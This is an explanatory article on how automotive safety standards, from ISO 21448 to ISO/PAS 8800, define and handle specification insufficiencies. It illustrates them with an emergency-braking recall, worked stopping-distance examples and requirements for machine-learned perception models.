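# Specification insufficiency in automotive safety standards, from ISO 21448 to ISO/PAS 8800

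## Why does a car need a safety standard for systems that are working as designed?

A car can behave dangerously even when every component does exactly what its designers intended. The specification, which describes what the vehicle or one of its parts should do, may have a gap or a mistake that makes the vehicle dangerous in certain situations. Automotive safety engineers call this specification insufficiency. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) addresses it in ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), and in ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which extends the idea to parts of the vehicle that use AI. Both build on an older standard, ISO 26262, which covers faults in a car's electronics and software.

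In May 2026, Hyundai recalled 421,078 Tucsons and Santa Cruz pickups from the 2025 and 2026 model years in the United States. The recall concerned their automatic emergency braking, which monitors the road ahead and brakes by itself when it calculates that a collision is near. According to NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, software in the front cameras could make the system "activate prematurely and unexpectedly apply the brakes". By late April, Hyundai had received 376 reports about the system (Consumer Reports, 2026). Four of them concerned crashes in which another vehicle hit a Hyundai from behind, and there were four injuries.

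The press treated the unexpected braking as a programming error, as in FOX Business' *Hyundai recalls over 421,000 vehicles to fix software bug causing unexpected braking*. But Hyundai told FOX Business that the system could be too sensitive to nearby objects "in certain driving scenarios" and so brake earlier than the driver expected. Its recall filing, which Pickup Truck Talk's *2025-2026 Hyundai Santa Cruz, Tucson Recall* (2026) reproduces, describes the new software as "tuned to better align with operator expectation". The software was faulty if it braked earlier than Hyundai's engineers had specified, but if it braked exactly when specified, the specification itself was wrong for the traffic these cars met. The word "tuned" suggests that the specification was wrong, though it does not prove it.

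Other manufacturers have had similar trouble. In March 2024 NHTSA began investigating unneeded emergency braking in Honda Insights and Passports, and it later opened a fuller engineering analysis of an estimated 295,125 vehicles. By then it had 475 separate incident reports, and drivers had reported three crashes and eight injuries in complaints sent directly to NHTSA.

Emergency braking is hard to specify because making the system more sensitive prevents more collisions but also causes more unnecessary braking. Even with perfect hardware, somebody has to choose the braking threshold for every kind of traffic the car will meet, including kinds that nobody has thought about.

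### What ISO 26262 takes for granted

ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for functional safety, which ISO defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Starting with the whole vehicle, engineers list the ways a malfunction could endanger people, judge how serious each one is, and set safety goals, such as that the car must not brake hard without a valid command. The rest of the series gives requirements for avoiding or controlling two kinds of failure that could violate those goals: random hardware failures, such as a chip wearing out, and systematic failures, which come from errors in design or programming and recur whenever the same conditions do.

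To call a behaviour a malfunction, an engineer must already know what the correct behaviour would have been. ISO 26262 therefore assumes that the intended functionality is itself safe and that danger comes from departures from it, as ISO explains in the introduction to ISO 21448. This was a reasonable starting point because the industry first conceived the standard around "commodity" systems such as braking and steering, according to *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2024), a set of slides from the British engineering company HORIBA MIRA. It is not difficult to say what a conventional brake should do when the driver presses the pedal, but it is much harder to say what a car should do about a plastic bag, a cyclist who wobbles, or a parked van on the inside of a bend.

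*AV Safety Ventures Beyond ISO 26262* (Yoshida, 2019) reports that the people behind ISO 26262 saw a need for a second standard because a driver-assistance system with compliant hardware and bug-free software could still fail on the road. ISO gives three examples: the system may not perceive its surroundings correctly, it may handle variations in sensor input or the environment poorly, or its decisions may differ from what the people around it expect. Hyundai's phrase about operator expectation would fit the third example quite well.

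ISO grants that a bad specification could be read as a systematic fault, which ISO 26262 already covers, but says the remedies differ. A tester normally finds a bug by comparing what the software does with what the specification requires. If the specification is wrong, software that follows it still passes the test, so finding the mistake takes some other source of knowledge about what would have been safe.

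ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is either a specification insufficiency or a performance insufficiency. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability, such as a camera's inability to see through fog.

### Risk, scenarios and levels of automation

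Harm, in these standards, means injury or damage to people's health, and a hazard is a potential source of harm. Hard braking on a clear motorway is a hazard whether or not anyone is driving behind. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be, so the same braking carries little risk on an empty road and high risk with a lorry ten metres behind. Engineers cannot eliminate risk, so ISO's goal is the absence of *unreasonable* risk, which leaves open who decides what is reasonable, and how.

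Whether the lorry is there depends on the scenario. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), the draft of ISO 21448 that went to a vote that year, describes a scenario as a sequence of scenes and the actions and events that link them. An action is something an actor does, such as switching on the hazard lights. An event is something that happens at a given moment, and the draft gives the example of a tree falling on the street 50 metres ahead. Developers also state an operational design domain (ODD) for each driving function, which is the set of road types, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it should work. The ODD limits the scenarios they have to consider, but a single ODD such as "motorways, daylight, dry weather" still contains an enormous number of them.

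Engineers classify driving automation by how much of the driving task the system performs, including steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings, responding to them and planning manoeuvres. At level 1 the system either steers or controls speed, and at level 2 it does both while the driver supervises. At level 3 it performs the whole task within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed for, but a person must be ready to take over on request. A level 4 system needs no such person inside its ODD, and a level 5 system would work wherever a human could drive. Emergency braking falls outside this scale because it intervenes only for a moment, but ISO 21448 covers emergency intervention systems as well as levels 1 to 5.

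Many of these functions depend on a perception model, software that turns camera, radar or lidar data into an account of what is around the car. Developers train it on examples instead of writing its rules line by line. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) describe the usual procedure in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*. Developers collect large amounts of sensor data, clean it, label it ("car", "pedestrian"), and choose the architecture of a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values. During training, an algorithm repeatedly runs the labelled examples through the network and adjusts the values to bring its answers closer to the labels. The developers then test the network on labelled examples they kept out of the training. A high score is good evidence of how the network will perform on data similar to what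 they collected, but much weaker evidence of how it will perform on anything else. The researchers point out that networks can give highly confident answers to inputs quite unlike their training data.

### From ISO/PAS 21448 to ISO/PAS 8800

Work on SOTIF probably began in 2016. *Development of the 2nd Edition of the ISO 26262* (Griessnig and Schnellbach, 2017) lists a working draft dated 24 February 2017, the earliest trace in the literature. In January 2019 ISO published ISO/PAS 21448, a 54-page document also titled *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019). It dealt mainly with emergency intervention systems and driver assistance at levels 1 and 2. Developers could also consider it for higher levels, but ISO warned that those levels might need additional measures.

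PAS stands for Publicly Available Specification. Henriksson and colleagues explain that a PAS closely resembles a planned standard, and that ISO publishes it early when the market needs guidance quickly. ISO must turn it into a full standard within six years or withdraw it.

ISO 21448 took about three and a half years to become a full standard. ISO published it in June 2022, when it had grown to 181 pages, and withdrew the 2019 version. The main changes ISO lists are a scope that covers all levels of driving automation, reworked definitions, more guidance, and a new Clause 13 on the operation phase, the period after customers have started to use a function. Clause 13 gives manufacturers a set of activities for handling problems discovered only on public roads.

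ISO was already preparing the AI document by then. It had registered the project, *Road Vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2021), on 10 September 2021, and it published ISO/PAS 8800 on 13 December 2024. A month later BSI, the British standards body, published *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), which applies the framework to a machine-learned object detector.

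ISO sells both documents for 227 Swiss francs each, so much public discussion relies on free previews and earlier drafts. The drafts' wording sometimes differs from the published text. For example, the published standard uses "performance insufficiency" instead of the 2021 draft's "performance limitation".

### Which document covers which cause of harm

In the introduction to ISO 21448, ISO sets out how the possible causes of a hazardous event map onto existing standards. In slightly shortened form:

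| Cause | Documents that cover it |
|---|---|
| Faults in electrical and electronic systems | ISO 26262 |
| Functional insufficiencies | ISO 21448 |
| Functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms | ISO 21448 |
| Poor design of displays and controls, leaving the user confused, overloaded or inattentive | ISO 21448; European Statement of Principles on human-machine interface |
| The technology itself, such as eye damage from a lidar beam | Specific standards, such as IEC 60825 |
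| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | ISO 21448; ISO 26262 |
| Attacks on security vulnerabilities | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| Infrastructure, communication between vehicles, external systems | ISO 21448; ISO 20077; ISO 26262; IEC 61508 |
| Surroundings, such as other road users, weather and electromagnetic interference | ISO 21448; ISO 26262; various others |

ISO added the row on AI-based algorithms after its 2021 draft, which already mentioned machine learning in the text and had an annex section on it. ISO/PAS 8800 is missing from the table because it did not exist yet. It covers hazards from all of the first three rows, because ISO adapted ISO 26262 to handle malfunctions of AI systems and extended ISO 21448 to handle their functional insufficiencies. It also covers some systems that ISO 21448 leaves out. For example, an engine control unit that uses AI to improve its performance does not need situational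 awareness, so it falls under ISO/PAS 8800 only.

Several rows name more than one standard, and the same event can belong to different rows depending on facts that an outsider cannot see. Suppose a car brakes for a shadow under a bridge. If a damaged sensor produced a false reading, ISO 26262 applies. If the sensor worked and the software applied its threshold correctly, but the threshold was unsuitable for bridges, ISO 21448 applies. If someone tampered with the software from outside, ISO/SAE 21434 applies.

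ISO 21448 also excludes deliberate abuse by the user. The 2021 draft gives the example of a driver who uses a substitute hand to fool the sensor that checks for hands on the wheel. The standard excludes older functions too, such as airbags and stability control, because engineers already have trusted ways of checking them. However, ISO noted in the same draft that SOTIF work could become relevant to airbags if a manufacturer replaced the usual accelerometer trigger with complex sensing of the road and the cabin.

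### Revisions under way

As of December 2026, both documents remain in print, and ISO has marked both for revision. ISO 21448 has had that status, stage 90.92 in ISO's numbering, since 14 October 2025, according to ISO's record. DIN's *Road vehicles* (2025), an entry in the German standards body's project list, gives the same day as the start of the revision and lists the international working group on functional safety as responsible for it. ISO began studying a working draft, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026), on 3 July 2026. The draft's scope still matches the 2022 text, including the division into specification and performance insufficiencies.

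ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026. It first proposed to continue the document as a two-part Publicly Available Specification, but abandoned both proposals. On 7 October 2026 it instead registered two projects for full International Standards: *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026), on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026), on general requirements. ISO does not formally list them as replacements, but they have the number 8800 and come from the same subcommittee, so they are almost certainly the successors. Part 2 is meant to contain requirements that apply to any AI technology, and later parts are meant to cover particular methods such as machine learning.

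The scope of ISO/PAS 8800 lists "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors", where ISO now uses "AI errors". The change may matter, but it is too early to tell whether the new series will drop the idea of an insufficiency or whether the new term is only shorthand. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) records a separate technical report, begun in June 2026, on how to use the existing ISO/PAS 8800.

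ISO 26262 is also being revised. The comment period on a working draft of its vocabulary, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2026), closed on 3 March 2026, and HORIBA MIRA expected the third edition in the last quarter of 2027. The draft still limits the series to hazards from malfunctioning behaviour, so for now the question of whether the intended behaviour is safe stays with ISO 21448.

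## When does ISO 21448 call a specification insufficient?

Entry 3.12 of ISO 21448 defines "insufficiency of specification", ISO's term for a specification insufficiency, by whether the specification can help to make the car behave dangerously. A specification can therefore be insufficient even if nothing is missing from it, and gaps alone do not make it insufficient.

### How the wording changed between 2021 and 2022

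In the 2021 draft, ISO defined an insufficiency of specification as a "specification, possibly incomplete, leading to hazardous behaviour" in combination with one or more triggering conditions. A triggering condition is a specific condition of a scenario that sets off the system's reaction, such as low sun shining into a camera. In the published text, ISO (2022) replaced "leading to" with "contributing to". It also added specifications that contribute to an inability to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, "a reasonably foreseeable indirect misuse".

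"Contributing" suits a car better because one component can compensate for another's shortcomings. Suppose the camera software was not required to recognise a trailer lying on its side, and the radar software was required to ignore stationary objects. Each decision might be harmless without the other, so an engineer could have argued under the draft that neither specification led to the crash, whereas under the published wording both contributed. ISO calls this a multiple-point functional insufficiency, meaning one that produces hazardous behaviour only together with insufficiencies in other parts of the system. A single-point functional insufficiency can produce hazardous behaviour by itself.

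Misuse means use in a way the manufacturer did not intend. A driver commits direct misuse by switching on a motorway function in town, where it does not react to a stop sign. ISO treats direct misuse as a possible triggering condition. A driver who falls asleep while a hands-free level 2 system is steering commits indirect misuse. The sleeping driver cannot correct the system when it steers badly, but does not cause the bad steering.

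ISO describes a case where such a system also has a camera that monitors the driver. The steering goes wrong under one triggering condition, and the camera fails to detect an inattentive driver under another. Harm can occur only if both conditions arise in the same scenario and the driver is inattentive. If the camera fails because, for example, it was never required to handle sunglasses, its specification is insufficient under the 2022 definition, even though the camera does not affect the steering. The draft definition did not explicitly cover such a gap.

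### Which gaps count

ISO gives two examples, both of incomplete specifications. In one, an adaptive cruise control system, which adjusts the car's speed to the vehicle ahead, follows too closely because the specification of the following distance is incomplete. In the other, a system cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the sign is not in its specification. A specification can also be insufficient if it covers the case but gets it wrong, since the words "possibly incomplete" do not require anything to be missing. In *STEAM & MoSAFE*, Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) give the example of a specification that sets an inadequate braking level for a given scenario.

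An incomplete specification is not necessarily insufficient. For example, the specification of a motorway function may not mention trams. This omission contributes to no hazardous behaviour as long as the function works only on motorways. If the manufacturer later allows the function in cities, the same omission may become a specification insufficiency, even though the rest of the text is unchanged.

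A reviewer cannot judge whether a specification is insufficient from its text alone. The reviewer also needs a triggering condition that the car can encounter and a hazardous behaviour that results. The relevant conditions depend on the car. In *Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality*, a doctoral thesis written in collaboration with Volkswagen, Zhu (2025) notes that sun glare may dazzle a camera-based system but have no effect on a lidar-based one.

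A specification can be insufficient before anything happens on the road, even though the definition uses the phrase "contributing to". ISO's notes to the definition refer to an *ability* to contribute to hazardous behaviour, and an insufficiency can be known or unknown at any point in the system's life. If the braking threshold in the recalled Hyundais was wrong, it was already wrong when the first car left the factory, before any of the 376 reports.

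ISO allows engineers to write "potential insufficiency of specification" when they have not yet established that a specification can contribute to hazardous behaviour. Unlike an unknown insufficiency, which is real but unnoticed, a potential insufficiency is a possible problem that somebody has noticed and that may turn out to be harmless. For example, if an engineer finds that the specification contains no response to temporary yellow lane markings, that gap is a potential insufficiency until analysis or a test shows that such markings can send the car into the wrong lane. ISO uses "potential" in the same way for triggering conditions and performance insufficiencies.

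Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, take the phrase "potential insufficiency of specification" to acknowledge that requirements may have gaps. The note about unknown insufficiencies probably acknowledges this more clearly, since a potential insufficiency is one that somebody already suspects. They are still right that ISO expects developers to find scenarios by repeated experiment, but presumes that they can make the specification complete enough before the cars go on sale.

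In ISO 21448, the specification also includes requirements that engineers derive from safety analyses or from assumptions about neighbouring systems, even if their company keeps them in databases it doesn't call "the specification". Mistakes and gaps in those requirements also count as specification insufficiencies.

### The whole car, its parts, and faults

A specification can go wrong at the level of the vehicle, where it describes what the whole car should do, or at the level of an element, which is a piece of hardware or software inside it. Performance insufficiencies belong mainly to elements. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's examples show the difference:

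| Level | Specification insufficiency | Performance insufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vehicle | Inadequate braking level for a given scenario | None in ISO's statement of scope |
| Element | Detection range badly chosen for the ODD | Object detector misses too many obstacles |

ISO 21448 is not quite consistent about the empty cell in this table. At the vehicle level, its scope mentions only specification insufficiencies. But a note to entry 3.8, which defines functional insufficiency, can be read as allowing both kinds at both levels, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima read it that way.

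When a triggering condition activates an insufficiency at the vehicle level, it leads directly to hazardous behaviour or a failure to deal with misuse. An insufficiency in an element first produces what ISO calls an output insufficiency, a bad result that the element passes to the rest of the system. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) lists missed objects, "ghost" objects that are not there, and wrong predictions of where something will move. In Zhu's example, the designers of a lane-keeping system did not consider coloured lane markings (a specification insufficiency), and its camera cannot tell a real marking from a reflection on water (a performance insufficiency). The system might then report a marking some distance from its true position, and the car could drive out of its lane.

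A bad output does not always matter. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that if a detector briefly misses an obstacle, the car can compensate by braking harder afterwards. If the detector keeps missing the obstacle during the approach, the car eventually runs out of room to stop. Their analysis method, MoSAFE, therefore looks for dangerous patterns of errors over time.

Whether a problem counts as one of these insufficiencies or as a systematic fault often depends on the initial description of the product. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the safety work behind BMW's first level 3 system and use potholes as an example. If the description requires the car to adapt its speed to bad road surfaces, a car that fails to slow down is malfunctioning, and ISO 26262 applies. Without that requirement, engineers who follow ISO 26262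 find no malfunction, derive no safety requirement and build no protection against potholes, and the same crash falls under ISO 21448 instead.

The physical state of a sensor can be just as hard to classify. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) places crashed firmware and a photodetector that has lost sensitivity under ISO 26262, and light scattered by airborne particles under ISO 21448. Some cases fit either standard, such as a sensor that drifts out of calibration as it ages. A cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside belongs partly to both.

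Werling and colleagues doubt that the separation is worth the effort. Engineers have to keep two sets of activities and documents consistent, and much of the work overlaps for level 3 and above, where the driver is a limited fallback. They agree that faults and performance problems need different measures, but they think one framework could cover both.

### Is a short detection range badly specified or badly performing?

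ISO lists the limited perception range of a sensor as a performance insufficiency, while Czarnecki and Kuwajima count a badly chosen detection range as a specification insufficiency. Both classifications can be right because a range can be too short for different reasons.

Suppose a car travels at 100 km/h, so that its speed *v* is 27.8 metres per second. It takes a time *t* of 0.5 seconds to react and then slows at a rate *a* of 6 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is:

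*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) = 13.9 + 64.4 ≈ 78 metres

If a detector finds obstacles 60 metres away, as its specification requires, and the car still hits a stationary obstacle, the specification is insufficient. If the specification instead requires 90 metres, which is adequate, and the detector achieves this in dry weather but only 60 metres in heavy rain, the detector has a performance insufficiency.

The rain case is harder to classify once the developers know about it. They could specify a lower speed for heavy rain. At 80 km/h, with the same reaction time and braking, the car would stop in about 52 metres, within the detector's range. If they keep 100 km/h, they are specifying a speed that they know is unsafe for the car in heavy rain, and a critic could fairly call that a specification insufficiency too. They could also change the classification without changing the car, by lowering the required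 range from 90 metres to 60. The detector would then meet its requirement in the rain, but the requirement would be wrong.

Detection rates raise the same difficulty. Werling and colleagues imagine a requirement to detect a pedestrian within 50 metres, with an error of at most one metre along the road. No current perception system can do this every time, so if the requirement allows no misses, intensive testing will always reveal a performance insufficiency. Developers can meet the requirement if it permits a certain rate of misses, but then they have to defend that rate.

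A missing requirement can look like a limit of the car's ability. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, describe a hypothetical automated car passing a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them. The car cannot correctly predict what the hidden pedestrian will do. They trace this to a specification insufficiency, which is that nobody specified occluded areas, where there may be people the car cannot see. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in such an area. Better sensors might help a little, but a requirement to allow for hidden pedestrians would give the developers a reason to make the car slow down.

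The label can affect what a team does next. According to *Risk Management Core* (2023), ISO 21448 contains general guidelines for identifying performance insufficiencies but refers to no method for addressing specification insufficiencies. A team that classifies the hidden pedestrian as a sensing problem may look for a better sensor and never reconsider the car's speed. Nolte and colleagues recommend analysing the car's behaviour before deciding whether a fault, a technical limit or a bad specification would cause it. In their example, the engineers would start from the fact that the car is going too fast to stop.

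### Ice plates on a truck

In ISO's cause-and-effect model, a triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency, which results in hazardous behaviour that causes a hazard. If the scenario also contains conditions in which the hazard can hurt somebody, the result is a hazardous event, and harm may follow if nobody controls it sufficiently. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the model with an automated car driving behind a truck that has plates of ice on it.

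The car has a performance insufficiency because its sensors can observe the load of a vehicle in front only to a limited extent. The ice on the truck is the triggering condition. The car does not detect the ice, so it does not adjust its distance, and this omission is the hazardous behaviour. Putze and colleagues stress that omissions make up an important share of hazardous behaviour. The resulting hazard is the unadjusted distance, which causes no harm while the ice stays on the truck. When the ice starts to fall, a hazardous event occurs, and the plates of ice may hit the car and injure the people inside.

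The car also has a specification insufficiency, because the evasive manoeuvre its developers specified for a falling load is inadequate. Here the triggering condition is the falling ice. Swerving can be a good response, but this car may endanger a vehicle in the next lane when it swerves, or start to swerve so violently that it endangers its own occupants. It could then collide with the other vehicle, roll over or run into oncoming traffic. It could also hit the ice if a basic accident-avoidance system cuts the manoeuvre short.

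The falling ice turns an existing hazard into a hazardous event for the car that follows too closely, but it is the triggering condition for the car that swerves badly. An analyst therefore cannot list triggering conditions without saying which insufficiency each one activates. Czarnecki and Kuwajima make a related distinction with an obstacle in the road. Its colour may affect whether a camera detects it, but not whether a failure to brake causes a collision. Road friction can affect the collision but not the camera image, while the obstacle's presence affects both.

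Putze and colleagues place the hazard earlier in the chain of events than the collision, so that analysts can identify ways to prevent the collision, such as emergency braking. ISO's own examples count the collision itself as a hazard.

The example also shows that a change to the specification can address a performance insufficiency. Without changing the sensors, developers could require the car to keep a longer distance behind every truck in freezing weather. The car would still not detect the ice, but this would matter much less.

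### The missing definition of hazardous behaviour

The unadjusted distance belongs in this chain only if it is hazardous behaviour, a term that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 defines. Putze and colleagues show that the obvious way to define it from the rest of ISO 21448 is circular. The standard's text and diagrams suggest that hazardous behaviour is behaviour that may lead to a hazard and that results from a functional insufficiency when a triggering condition activates it. But the standard defines a hazard as a potential source of harm "caused by the hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level", and its definitions of triggering condition, specification insufficiency and performance insufficiency also contain "hazardous behaviour".

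ISO defines SOTIF, the purpose of the standard, in terms of hazards and functional insufficiencies, so Putze and colleagues conclude that the gap leaves SOTIF itself without a clear definition. They needed one to derive validation targets, such as a number of hours driven without a given event, because counting events requires knowing which ones qualify.

Their repair starts from harm and builds each term only on earlier ones, an arrangement they call recursive:

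- **Harm** keeps its definition from ISO 26262.
- **Hazard** is a potential source of harm. They take this shorter definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for people who write safety standards.
- **Hazardous behaviour** is behaviour of the functionality that can lead to a hazard.
- **Triggering condition** and **functional insufficiency** keep their wording from ISO 21448, which now rests on a defined term.

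This removes the circularity with very few changes, but it sets no threshold for how dangerous a behaviour must be to count as hazardous. A car that passes a school at 30 km/h is a potential source of harm even if it is driven correctly. On a literal reading, then, almost all driving could lead to a hazard, and almost every specification for a moving car would contribute to hazardous behaviour.

Engineers need a threshold, and ISO hints at one in its entry on acceptance criteria, which mentions physical parameters that define when a behaviour counts as hazardous. A developer might choose a minimum following distance. But then the judgement that a specification is insufficient depends on another value the developer specified, which can also be wrong.

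Zhu defines hazardous behaviour differently, as "external, observable, and unintended vehicle behavior". Testers can check this from outside the car, but the word "unintended" is a problem. In entry 3.14, ISO defines "intended functionality" as "specified functionality". If "unintended" correspondingly means "not specified", a car that follows a dangerous specification exactly is doing what its developers intended, so its behaviour cannot be hazardous. By definition, there would then be no specification insufficiencies at the vehicle level. Zhu's definition works only if "unintended" means not what people wanted the car to do, whatever they wrote in the specification.

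### When "intended" means "specified"

Putze and colleagues criticise entry 3.14 but leave it as it is. They observe that society's demands, the engineers' intention and the resulting specification can all differ, and that consistent terminology is not necessarily reasonable or useful. ISO makes a similar substitution in a note to its definition of the ODD, where "designed" means "specified".

Suppose engineers want a car to leave 1.5 metres when it overtakes a cyclist, but somebody writes 1.0 metre in the specification. Under ISO 21448, the intended functionality is then to leave 1.0 metre. The standard still covers the danger, because a specification that contributes to hazardous behaviour is insufficient whatever anybody had in mind. Now suppose a second team writes 1.0 metre because it does not know that cyclists need more room. The standard's vocabulary describes both errors in the same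 way, although the first team needs to check its documents more carefully and the second needs to learn more about cyclists.

ISO 26262 might treat the first team differently. Koopman and Widen summarise that standard as counting unintended behaviour "with respect to its design intent" as malfunctioning. A car that leaves 1.0 metre is malfunctioning if the design intent was 1.5 metres, but not if the specification determines the intent.

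Werling and colleagues object to the word "intended" for another reason. They consider a sensor's shortcomings separate from the intended functionality, since nobody intends a car to miss a pedestrian. But ISO describes intended behaviour as what the developer considers nominal after allowing for the components' inherent limits. On that reading, a known weakness of the camera can become part of the intended behaviour.

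Researchers call the difference between intention and specification the semantic gap. Some of these differences do not count as insufficiencies under ISO 21448. ISO notes that the behaviour a developer specified may fail to match what the driver expects without posing an unreasonable risk. For example, a car might wait so long at every junction that its passengers stop using it. Even if no engineer intended this, the specification is insufficient under ISO 21448 only if the waiting can contribute to an injury.

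## What does ISO/PAS 8800 add for trained models?

ISO/PAS 8800 extends the search for specification insufficiencies to the examples through which developers convey part of what they want from a trained model. If a conventional program overtakes cyclists too closely, an engineer can look up the required distance in the specification. For a trained model, that distance may be conveyed only through examples. ISO/PAS 8800 helps most when someone on the project already knows which objects and situations the car will encounter, and much less when one of them is missing from the requirements at every level.

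### When examples stand in for requirements

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) lists the use of training data "in place of a detailed specification" among the difficulties of making machine learning safe. If the written requirement is to detect pedestrians, somebody still has to decide whether that includes a person on a kick scooter, or a mechanic whose legs stick out from under a van. Often the person who labels the training images decides. The model learns from the label, so the labeller has in effect set a requirement, perhaps without anyone reviewing it.

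Developers can write some of these decisions down. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example published by BSI, describes a road-sign detector whose labellers must draw boxes around the whole of a sign even when something hides part of it. Without this rule, two labellers could box the same sign differently and the model would learn from both. But developers can't write rules that cover every image. If they had a complete specification of correct outputs, they would have little need to train a model, and Burton considers such a specification feasible only for the most trivial applications.

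The ISO 21448 definition of specification insufficiency is harder to apply to a trained model, because it is unclear whether the training set is part of the specification. If it is, a training set without wheelchair users makes the specification insufficient. If the training set is only material for building the model, the same omission causes a performance insufficiency, because the model was required to detect pedestrians and cannot detect some of them. Both readings seem somewhat defensible. The choice matters less under ISO/PAS 8800, because engineers have to look for insufficiencies in the dataset itself and trace each dataset requirement to a safety requirement on the AI system.

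A model can also learn unintended patterns from its training examples. Burton lists spurious correlations in the training data as a cause of false detections. For example, if nearly every stop sign in the images stands next to a white line across the road, the model may report a stop sign wherever it finds such a line. The problem would lie in the examples even if the written requirement and all the labels were correct.

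### From cause to failure

ISO/PAS 8800 contains a causal model of how functional insufficiencies arise in an AI system, which ISO uses to derive safety requirements and measures for reducing risk. Clause 6.7 describes the model under headings on the cause-and-effect chain, classes of root cause, and the classification of errors by their effect on safety. The free previews show these headings but not the text under them. Burton's public model has the same aim, though the two models may differ in detail. In 2022, Burton proposed that ISO/PAS 8800, then in preparation, refer to a causal model of this kind.

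Burton's chain begins with a cause, such as a training set with few pedestrians at night. This leaves the model with an insufficiency, in this case poor generalisation to dark images. A triggering condition, such as a pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road, then exposes the insufficiency, and the model makes an error by reporting no pedestrian. The error becomes a safety-related failure if the software that processes the model's output does not compensate for it. Engineers can break the chain by removing the cause during design or by catching the error during operation, for example by comparing the camera's result with radar data.

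In an example analysis of a pedestrian detector, Burton lists underspecification as one cause of poor generalisation, which leads to missed or misclassified pedestrians. The design measure against it is a balanced training set, and the metric is how much of the engineers' ODD description the data cover. However, the data can cover the whole description and still lack something the engineers left out of it.

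The same weakness appears in the mathematics. Burton treats a safety requirement as a contract, with assumptions *A* about the inputs and guarantees *G* about the outputs. A system *M* fulfils the contract if, for every input *i* in the input space:

*A*(*i*) ⇒ *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*))

Nobody can test every input, so Burton also defines a measured failure rate, λ:

λ = (tested inputs that satisfy *A* but break *G*) / (tested inputs that satisfy *A*)

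The system is acceptable if 1 − λ is above a chosen criterion. Suppose 10,000 test images satisfy the assumptions and the detector breaks a guarantee on 20 of them, so that λ is 0.2 per cent. The team then adds 50 images of wild boar on the road, and the detector misses every boar. If the guarantees mention only vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, these misses break none of them, and λ falls slightly, to 20/10,050. If the assumptions exclude animals, the new images are not counted. Neither result shows that the guarantees should have covered boar. Burton calls an argument that the requirements are free from significant specification insufficiencies "essential", but leaves it out of the paper.

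One section of ISO/PAS 8800 appears from its title to address this problem. Section G.6, "Alignment of intention", is in an annex on architectural and development measures. AI researchers usually use "alignment" to mean making a system do what people want, so the section is probably about models that learn something other than what their developers meant. The previews do not include its text, and the title alone is not enough to confirm this. The section is less than a page long in the August 2024 draft, and the annex is informative, so it contains guidance but no requirements.

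### Deriving requirements for a model

Clause 9 covers AI safety requirements. The engineers responsible for the vehicle assign safety requirements to the AI system, and the AI team then refines them. According to Hawkins's restatement of the rules, each refined requirement must have one of two origins. The first is an input from outside the AI system, which can be an assigned safety requirement, an assumption or a critical scenario. The second is a possible cause of functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions. This second origin helps find gaps, because someone who discovers a weakness in the model or its data can add a requirement that the vehicle engineers did not assign.

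The team also refines the input space, the range of inputs the AI system is expected to handle. Hawkins divides it into a semantic part, which describes the roads, weather and objects in the ODD, and a syntactic part, which describes the data themselves, such as the size and resolution of the images. If the AI system meets its requirements in only part of the input space, the team must report this to the developers of the surrounding system. They might then allow the car to drive only in lighter fog.

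In Hawkins's example, the road-sign detector has to find stop signs. A safety analysis of the whole vehicle first sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Dividing by the number of signs the car can expect to pass gives a permissible probability of missing any one sign. The camera records each sign in many frames, so the system architect decides how many detections the car needs before it responds. The car's speed and braking performance determine how far away it must detect the sign. From all this, Hawkins arrives at three requirements:

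- The detector must find a stop sign in 95 per cent of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- It must not report a stop sign where there is none, with a threshold of 99 per cent per frame.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The team then evaluates the detector by mean average precision, a single score that reflects how many signs it finds, how many of its reports are correct, and how well its boxes fit the signs. The score must be at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare and for signs that are damaged or partly hidden.

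A team can specify the wrong thing at every step. Hawkins does not state how many misses are permissible, but suppose the car may miss one sign in 200. A detector might find 19 of every 20 signs in every frame but never find the twentieth because it is faded. If each sign appears in the same number of frames and the team counts all frames together, the detector meets the 95 per cent requirement exactly but misses ten signs in 200. A limit on consecutive misses would rule out this detector. Burton mentions such limits as a possible addition to average failure rates.

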